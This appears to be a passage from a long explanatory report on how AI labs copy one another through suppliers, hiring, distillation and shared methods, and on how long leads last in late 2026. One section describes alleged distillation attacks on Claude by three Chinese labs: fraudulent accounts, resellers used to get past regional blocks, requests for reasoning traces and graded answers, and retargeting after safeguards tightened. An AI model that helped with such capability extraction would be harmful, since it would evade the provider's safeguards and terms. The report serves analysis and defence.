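What the hackers took is much less certain. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites a Wired report that they may have obtained details of how labs train their models. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than four terabytes of data, but Mercor had not confirmed this when TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* appeared. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training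 data had been exposed.

A breach at a shared supplier could expose several labs' instructions at once, which a departing researcher would not usually do. But there is no public sign that any lab obtained or used the stolen material. The breach did little to reduce labs' dependence on Mercor, whose revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion and had bought Deeptune, a maker of environments.

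### American suppliers and Chinese labs

American suppliers also sell to Chinese labs. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure is rough because it comes from two data entrepreneurs who relied on market-size estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the sales include some environments, but that nobody has estimated how much the labs spend on them.

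Max Fenkell of Scale argues in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026) that such sales help narrow America's lead, because the data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". Scale refuses to sell data to Chinese labs and competes with companies that do, so it benefits if customers believe his argument. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government could use existing law to stop the sales.

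Mercor's competitors have accused it of selling data to China that was made for OpenAI and Anthropic. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Foody confirmed having Chinese customers, said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping them copy American models. Even if Mercor never resells a customer's data, its Chinese customers may benefit from what it learned while working for American labs.

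China has its own suppliers. Huxiu reports that one recording of a person using an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150–450), and that some buyers pay for exclusive rights there too.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, in the strict sense, trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the finished text because they show how likely each alternative was. Customers of a closed lab mostly see only the text, so a rival usually has to use a simpler method. It sends the teacher many prompts, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to write answers like the rest.

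Training on a rival model's outputs can transfer a skill without revealing how the rival model acquired it. A lab that trains on Claude's programming answers may get a model that programs much better, but it doesn't learn which training environments Anthropic used, how Anthropic scored the model's attempts or which experiments failed.

DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration in January 2025, when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate), with R1 as the teacher. The percentages below are scores on AIME, a hard American maths exam; MATH, a collection of competition maths problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

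| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on the maths exam. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored only 47%. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

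The smaller students scored well below R1, by amounts that varied with the test. The smallest scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. Its GPQA score is even worse than it looks, because the questions have four options and guessing would earn 25%.

A rival could not count on doing as well with a closed model. DeepSeek could train the students on R1's full reasoning, but OpenAI, for example, hid o1's. Alibaba had also already pretrained the students, so the 4 billion tokens were far from all the training that went into them. The three tests cover only maths and science, so they are weak evidence of whether the students matched R1 on other tasks.

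### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can give a several-fold saving in the compute needed for a broad range of abilities. In the Qwen results, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI thinks such a large difference makes any single benchmark a poor guide.

Its broader evidence is also indirect. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI describes as distilled from larger models, may have several times fewer parameters than those models. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

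Epoch AI doubts that a saving of this size would make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A leading lab could also withhold its best model or offer it only to selected customers, so rivals would have to train on the outputs of a weaker one.

### The accusations against three Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the labs got around this by going through resellers. The exchange counts below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The token counts assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI's figure, taken from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

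| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, tool use |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. On these assumptions it collected less than half as much text as it had used to distil R1 into Qwen, so this campaign alone is unlikely to explain much of its progress. MiniMax collected more than thirty times as much as DeepSeek used for Qwen, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

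The labs allegedly wanted more than finished answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed responses and to grade answers against a list of criteria. A lab can use such grades in reinforcement learning, so that its model learns from its own attempts as judged by Claude's standards.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. But it did not publish the underlying records, and it can see what the labs asked Claude but not how they used the answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It competes with the labs, and it supports export controls, which it argues look less effective than they are because of distillation. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed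 reported the accusations.

Fortune (2026) describes uncertainty over where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models, but it accuses these labs of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Some researchers look for distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI says that one such comparison could be read as showing that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give it. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models. As with shared mistakes, similar word use could also come from public text.

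Distillers who are blocked from one model may just switch to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports allegations that the two labs trained newer models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

### Shared aims and copied abilities

Shared suppliers can lead labs to aim for the same abilities even when the labs train their models differently. Two labs that buy the same spreadsheet environment may use quite different architectures and reinforcement learning methods. They may also buy it before either knows whether the training will work, so this can be correlated search. Distilling a rival's model is fast following, because that model must already have the ability.

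A lab that relies on distillation may catch up on one skill without learning how to develop the next. Lambert points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many kinds of environment. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to be more interested in training on recorded solutions, because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to build.

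Distillation can still affect what a follower works on. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab that reacts this way will tend to improve at whatever its rival has just improved at. But a lab that acquires coding skills through distillation can also use the compute it saves to pursue an idea that nobody else is trying.

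A lab can also use a rival's model to do some of a supplier's work. According to Anthropic, distillers use models like Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so buying 20,000 from a supplier would cost $4 million to $40 million. Tasks written by a model may be of lower quality, however.

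## Whether faster sharing narrows the search

A lab that can copy a rival's method has less reason to keep working on its own alternative. If every lab copies, their models improve at first, but the labs may abandon ideas that would eventually have done better. Simulations and experiments suggest that this can happen, depending on the kind of problem and the kind of sharing.

### Exploring and exploiting

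*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of familiar ones. An organisation needs both, but exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience tend increasingly to favour it. Each improvement to a familiar method also makes unfamiliar ones look worse by comparison.

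In March's simulation, an organisation of 50 people tries to learn 30 facts. The members start with random beliefs. The organisation updates its official beliefs by learning from the members who know more than it does, while the members adopt the official beliefs, including the wrong ones. The organisation learns the most when it learns quickly and its members learn slowly, because members who have already adopted the official beliefs have nothing left to teach it.

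Until the group settled on a common view, fast learners benefited from having slow learners in it, but slow learners did not benefit from the fast ones. March therefore saw no obvious reason for anyone to choose to learn slowly. If the members are labs and the official beliefs are the field's standard methods, a lab that sticks to its own approach helps its rivals and puts itself at a disadvantage.

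When members of the simulated organisation adopted its official beliefs quickly, replacing some of them with newcomers improved what the organisation knew, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people who left. The newcomers helped because their beliefs were different, so recruits who already thought like the organisation would have added much less. An AI lab that hires from a rival may benefit in the same way if the recruit has learned different methods, but the move can also make the two labs more alike, as it can for chip makers.

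### Simulated groups that share too much

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people working on a problem with many fairly good solutions and few excellent ones. Each person could make small changes to their own solution or copy a better one from a neighbour. Someone making only small changes could get stuck on a fairly good solution, because every small change made it worse. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, the group improved quickly, then settled on one solution and stopped improving. Groups in which each member saw only a few neighbours improved more slowly but found better solutions in the long run.

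*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that scientists could be more reliable when they knew less about one another's results. In Zollman's model, researchers choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every researcher tries the treatment they prefer 1,000 times, then sees some or all of the others' results. Only researchers who use the new treatment produce evidence about it, so if unlucky results turn everyone against it, nobody will discover the mistake.

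The researchers in Zollman's model share all their evidence and can still settle on the worse option, because they stop collecting evidence about the better one. Publishing every result would not prevent this mistake. In an informational cascade, by contrast, people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them.

The effect depends heavily on how hard the treatments are to tell apart. With Zollman's numbers, the new treatment looks worse than the old one about 46% of the time after 1,000 trials, and still about 42% of the time when ten researchers pool 10,000 trials. If the new treatment works 52.5% of the time instead, it looks worse about 5% of the time after 1,000 trials and almost never after 10,000.

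Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with many settings. For ten researchers, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With Zollman's original success rates and 100 researchers, those who saw everyone's results chose correctly 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Those who saw only two neighbours' results were always right but took 1,977 rounds.

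Limited communication therefore helps when there are few researchers, little data and only small differences between the options. The largest bets in AI may meet these conditions, because there are few frontier labs and each can afford only a few full-size training runs. Small changes to a training recipe probably don't, because labs can test them cheaply. When one method works far better than its rivals, as reasoning models did on maths, the difference is large enough for labs to recognise easily.

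Rosenstock and colleagues point out that cutting off data is an odd remedy for having too little of it. Researchers could instead share everything while some keep testing the less popular option. In a related model with eight researchers, limited communication worked better than full communication when each researcher tried the option they thought worse 5% of the time, but full communication worked better at 35%. A few labs committed to unusual methods, such as Ineffable Intelligence, might therefore protect the field from this kind of error better than secrecy would.

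### Experiments with people

Experiments with human groups have produced conflicting results. For *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 worked on a complex problem and shared information through different networks. Groups did better when information spread faster, even though the problem had features that should have favoured slower sharing. One reason was that the network affected how much people explored.

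Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite among 180 people with statistical training. The task resembled everyday machine learning. In one contest, participants predicted a large company's weekly sales using any combination of 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, they could change one variable or copy somebody else's model. In half the groups, everyone could see the whole group's best models, while in the other half each person could see only four neighbours' models.

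After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the groups with limited sharing. But in all eight pairs of groups, the one with limited sharing eventually found the better model. Four of the groups with limited sharing found the best possible model, and none of the fully connected groups did. People chose to explore equally often in both kinds of group, but those with limited sharing started from more varied points, so the same amount of exploration covered a wider range of models.

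The rules made it hard to recover from early copying. Participants could change only one variable at a time, and the software rejected any change that made the model worse, so nobody could accept a worse model on the way to a better one. AI labs can start a new line of research from scratch, although a lab under pressure to improve its scores with every release may behave much like the participants.

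Whether fast or slow sharing works better also depends on how people copy each other. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic produced both results in simulations. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, fast sharing works better when people adopt the most common solution, while slower sharing works better when they copy the most successful member, as labs do when they rush to reproduce the leader's latest model.

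*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) distinguishes two ways of learning from neighbours, using simulated problem solvers with different skills. A solver who copies moves to a neighbour's solution, while one who collaborates asks what the neighbour would try next from the current position. When 16 solvers faced a hard problem and mostly copied, their best solution was worse than if they had all worked alone. When they mostly collaborated, it was better than working alone, and more connections helped.

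By this distinction, distilling a rival's model is copying, while hiring a researcher can be either. A recruit who rebuilds the old employer's system spreads it, but one who brings different training to the new lab's problem may suggest something neither lab would have tried alone.

Sharing can also affect facts and theories differently. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that people in tightly knit groups gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories to explain it.

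### A contest with open and closed code

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, measured variety directly in a field experiment. They gave 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, two weeks to work on a problem from Harvard Medical School. The task was to write a program that identified the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. The program had to be accurate and run quickly on an ordinary computer.

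Boudreau and Lakhani divided the contestants at random into three groups of equal size and similar skill. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code. In the open group, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group worked privately for the first week and openly for the second. Each group had the same prize money, but in the open group half of it went to people whose code the winners said they had used. Contestants in every group could see one another's scores.

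Three experts then recorded which of ten basic techniques each of the 654 programs used. They counted each distinct combination as one approach.

| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

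The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, partly because it submitted far fewer programs. It tried more approaches per program, but its programs were more concentrated on a few approaches. By a standard measure of concentration, the closed group's programs were as spread out as if divided equally among ten approaches, and the open group's among about seven. The smaller number of programs can explain only a little of that gap.

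The open group's narrower search produced a much better winner, with a best score of 100 against the closed group's 71. The open group's leading contestants improved almost in step, each building on the others' latest code. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked every approach by the best score anyone achieved with it, and all the open group's programs used approaches from the top half. But the typical contestant gained nothing, since the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

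There was only one group of each kind, so luck may have influenced the results, although the third group's best score and number of approaches both fell between those of the other two. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that open code will not always give the best results. It suited this problem because one good approach left a lot of room for small improvements. If the early leaders had chosen an approach with little room for improvement, the open group might have got stuck on it.

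Each program in the open group came with its score, so contestants knew how well a rival's approach worked before they copied it. Their search still narrowed. The closed group knew that better scores were possible but not how to achieve them, roughly like a lab watching rivals' product launches. The experiment is good evidence that fast following can narrow later research, but it doesn't test whether labs also join one another's unproven bets, because no group saw what its rivals planned to try before the scores came in.

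### Letting a rival take the risk

Contestants in the open group also worked less, reporting an average of 10 hours compared with 14 in the closed group. Each active contestant submitted about three programs instead of seven. They may have needed fewer attempts because they could learn from other people's. But fewer contestants took part, which suggests that some saw less reason to compete when anyone could use their work.

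AI labs may have an even stronger incentive to hold back, since a rival that copies a method usually pays nothing for it. Suppose a risky project costs $60 million and has a 25% chance of success. A success is worth $400 million to a lab that keeps the method secret, but only $100 million to each of five labs if they all have it. A lab that could keep the secret would earn $100 million on average before costs, so it would go ahead. If rivals could copy a success at once, it would earn only $25 million, so it would not try. Yet the five labs together would have earned $125 million on average from a $60 million project. Each lab would prefer that another pay for the attempt, which is known as free-riding.

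The lab does not need permanent secrecy to go ahead. If the extra $300 million from having the method alone came in evenly over two years, a head start of a little over 11 months would be enough to cover the cost. Fast copying does little to discourage cheap experiments. If the same project cost $20 million, it would be worth trying even if every rival copied it immediately.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews economic models that give other reasons to expect too little variety. In one, researchers crowd into the dominant technology even though society would benefit if some kept developing an alternative. In another, firms race towards the discoveries that pay soonest and neglect those with larger long-term benefits.

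Competition for first place encourages a wider search. March notes that a firm with many rivals can improve its chance of coming first by taking risks, even if its average result gets worse. Suppose a lab switches to a method whose average result is half a standard deviation lower but whose results vary twice as much. Its chance of beating a single rival falls from 50% to 41%, but its chance of coming first against nine rivals rises from 10% to 17%. This helps explain why investors fund unusual AI companies that will probably fail. A lab that can do well in second or third place has less reason to take such risks.

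Sharing failures, unlike sharing successes, reduces the work needed to explore. Suppose one of twenty ideas works, and five labs each test one idea a month. If they keep their results private and each tests the ideas in random order, the first success comes after 3.9 months on average. If they share their failures and avoid testing the same idea, the average falls to 2.5 months.

Labs may trust shared failures too much, as they may a recruit's memories of failed experiments. If the one good idea has an even chance of failing any single test, labs that treat a rival's failure as final will discard it half the time. If five labs worked separately, each would eventually test the idea, and at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Labs that share could do just as well, and sooner on average, if they retested the ideas that had failed.

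### Has AI research narrowed?

To see whether AI research was narrowing, Klinger and colleagues used software to identify the topics of papers in a large online archive, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across those topics. They reported in a 2022 revision of the study that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and did less work on other methods, health and AI's effects on society.

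The study predates ChatGPT, so its findings describe an earlier period of AI research. It also doesn't explain why companies' research was narrower. Companies may have copied one another, but they also had more of the data and chips that deep learning needs than academics did.

By contrast, the survey of attention designs discussed earlier found growing variety among language models released up to 2026. The two findings are compatible because one concerns all AI research and the other a single component of language models. Researchers can concentrate on language models and still try more ways of building them. Openly published methods may have encouraged this variety, since developers such as Z.ai could adopt another lab's design and vary it.

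Neither study measures what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now trying in private. Klinger and colleagues mainly compare companies with universities, and the attention survey covers only models with public designs. Papers have also become a worse guide to the leading labs' research. If Google DeepMind holds back papers on generative AI but still publishes its work on proteins, its published research will look more varied even if the research it does hasn't changed.

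## How long leads last

If labs can copy one another within months, the leader in public rankings should change often, with rivals close behind. The 2026 rankings roughly fit this pattern. But rankings compare released products, and late in the year OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had better, unreleased models.

### The gaps in late 2026

A public lead at the top can last only weeks. Google took first place on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October, and by 18 November its newest model was third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mozilla puts the best open-weight models about four months behind. Chinese labs make many of those models, so the open-weight gap and the Chinese gap are largely the same.

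In April Epoch AI described both gaps as roughly constant, probably because the difference in compute had not changed much. It doubts that Chinese labs will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres and export controls limit China's chip supply. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said the gap may be "actually widening".

Whether a gap seems to close also depends on how one measures it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a frontier developer, which spends more on compute every year, with one that spends a fixed amount and gains only from better chips and shared methods. The first developer's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the second's by a smaller factor a. If P(C) is the score that a model earns with compute C, and both start with C₀, the gap after t years is

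P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If the score has a ceiling, as a percentage of correct answers does, this gap eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach the ceiling. If the score has no ceiling, as with the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap generally closes only when the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log log C.

A lead measured in time can grow even while test scores converge. Suppose two labs start with the same effective compute, and the leader's grows tenfold a year while the follower's grows fourfold. The follower reaches the leader's three-year level after five years and its six-year level after ten, so the delay grows from two years to four. If both labs' models by then answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores would be about equal.

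### Google falls behind and catches up

Google fell from first place to well behind and returned to first within a year. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes the decline, and Artificial Analysis' later rankings show the recovery.

| Date | Google's public position |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 outperforms every rival, and OpenAI declares a "code red" |
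| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its release date, and Shazeer and Jumper announce their departures |
| August 2026 | Google's best released model trails Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, takes first place |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon comes third |

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding. One told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals were moving ahead on coding and agents. Google's priorities therefore differed from its rivals' for months, even though it could see their products. By August 2026 coding had become a "big focus" inside the lab. This looks like fast following on the scale of a whole research programme, since Google changed course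 after its rivals' bet had succeeded.

Google rose from about sixth place to first in less than three months, but building Gemini 4 took longer than that. Google said in August that training had already begun. The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro had probably made the lab look weaker than it was. Google also recovered after Shazeer and Jumper left, though people who had just left may have contributed a good deal to a model already in training.

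### Models that outsiders cannot use

On 4 December, Anthropic published a chart of its progress that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier. It also ended with an unreleased model, which Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes as a step beyond GPT-6.2.

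Suppose a leader holds each model for four months before releasing it, while a follower releases its models at once. If the follower's public models trail the leader's by four months, the real gap is eight months. If both wait equally long, the public gap matches the real one. Open-weight developers compete partly by releasing early, so the four-month figure probably understates how far behind they are.

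### Separating compute from secret methods

A lab with more chips could stay ahead even if every idea leaked. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of compute, shared methods and private ones. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and fitted this equation:

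ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. β₀ is a constant. The last three terms represent what compute does not explain:

- δ is the same for all models from the same period, so it captures progress that the whole field shares.
- ν is the same for all models from one developer, and is the "secret sauce" of the title.
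- ε is what remains for each individual model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing one of the other terms by β converts it into compute. Shared progress between the first period and the last came to 0.69, so a developer in the last period could reach a given score with about 7.5 times less compute than in the first (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5).

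Compute still accounted for 80–90% of frontier performance, according to Mertens and colleagues, because it grew so much more than the other factors. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best of the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much compute by the study's estimates.

Methods mattered much more for small models. The compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and shared progress and proprietary methods contributed about equally to the reduction.

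The differences between developers were large. The table shows how much more each one got from the same compute than small developers did. The study gives the figures for Microsoft and DeepSeek, and the others are calculated from its coefficients.

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 times | Yes |
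| xAI | About 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | About 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | About 9 times | No |
| Google | About 6 times | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | No |

The study's results are least certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the labs whose secrets matter most, because the data include only a few of their models and use outsiders' estimates of their compute. Mertens and colleagues still found compute to be the main driver at the frontier when they excluded the models that relied on those estimates.

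A developer's secret sauce here means anything it does consistently well, including collecting better data and training on stronger models' outputs. Nvidia, for example, made its small Minitron model by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. Counting only the retraining compute makes Nvidia look extremely efficient.

The 80–90% figure is also easy to misread because it describes models released more than a year and a half apart. A lead is a difference between rivals at the same moment, when their compute differs by far less than 5,000 times. A secret method that tripled a lab's efficiency would hardly show up beside 5,000-fold growth in compute. But if efficiency improves fourfold each year, the pace Amodei gave, that method would put the lab more than nine months ahead of a rival with the same chips.

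The equation also gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period, so it can show that some developers had better methods than others, but not how long they kept that advantage to themselves. The regression places the whole 7.5-fold gain from shared progress before the middle of 2024, which is hard to believe and may reflect which models were in the sample.

The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because the study had no figures for the compute they use when reasoning. Methods may have become more important since then. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The study's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about forty times that. Either the estimate is much too high, or the best labs have since learned to train better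 models with far less compute.

### Spillovers run both ways

Epoch AI argues that copying cannot close a large gap in compute, because both sides copy. The leader can use the follower's methods too, especially if the follower publishes them. Researchers also move in both directions, from OpenAI to Mistral and from universities to the richest labs. If both sides adopt a method that makes training five times as efficient, a leader with ten times the follower's compute still has ten times as much.

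Some shared methods even widen the gap, because they help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of the network for each token might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the benefit grew steadily, it would rise by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. Sharing the design would then turn a tenfold advantage in compute into an effective advantage of about thirteenfold.

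Copying doesn't free followers from doing their own research either. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out themselves. Distillation favors followers more than other kinds of copying do, since a leader gains little from a weaker model's answers, but Epoch AI doubts that even distillation would make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

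The argument explains why followers stay behind, but it explains less well why the gap is so small. At Amodei's pace, a tenfold disadvantage should put a lab about 20 months behind, not four. Distillation could account for much of the difference. Leaders also use a lot of compute to serve customers, and the real gap may be longer than four months because they have unreleased models.

A large gap in compute can briefly stop mattering, as happened with reasoning models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute to train as R1, which matched its performance. Epoch AI accepts that such breakthroughs might let a poorer lab compete at the frontier.

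### When AI does part of the research

So far, labs have learned from one another mainly through people and their writing. AI is now taking over some of the labs' research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

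METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI had sped Anthropic up. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

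The effect of a leader's speedup on a rival depends on whether the rival speeds up too. Suppose a rival is four months behind when the leader's pace rises to 1.9 times its previous rate. A year later, the position would be as follows.

| What the rival does | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up just as much, four months later | 7.6 | 4 |
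| Speeds up to 1.4 times the old pace at once | 10 | 7 |
| Stays at the old pace | 14.8 | 14.8 |

Anthropic seems to think that information about its acceleration would help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The headline figure was also less precise in public. In August Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document described a true figure above two as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

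The blogger nostalgebraist proposes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration may reflect catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace made no similar jump until late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, both labs got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

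That would change how we interpret OpenAI's lead with o1. Anthropic launched its first reasoning model less than six months after o1's preview, and may have rebuilt the basic method within weeks. But it would have needed about a year to get the same speedup in progress from the method. A rival can evidently match a product long before it can improve as quickly as the lab that made it.

Google's account suggests that followers have a better chance of catching up. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place later that month, so a lab with enough chips could apparently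 still catch up without much help from automated research. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also doubts that AI is about to take over the labs' research. For tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, Naam found that estimates based on benchmark scores implied lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's records of research tasks and 41 times those in Google's. If real research is that much harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest, rivals have longer to catch up before automation gives the leader a lasting advantage. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, which publishes less.

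### What the loss curves tell a rival

Until November 2026, outsiders had no systematic view of how well the leading labs' pretraining was going. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the loss of OpenAI's main models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. He accepted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Anthropic followed within two weeks with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

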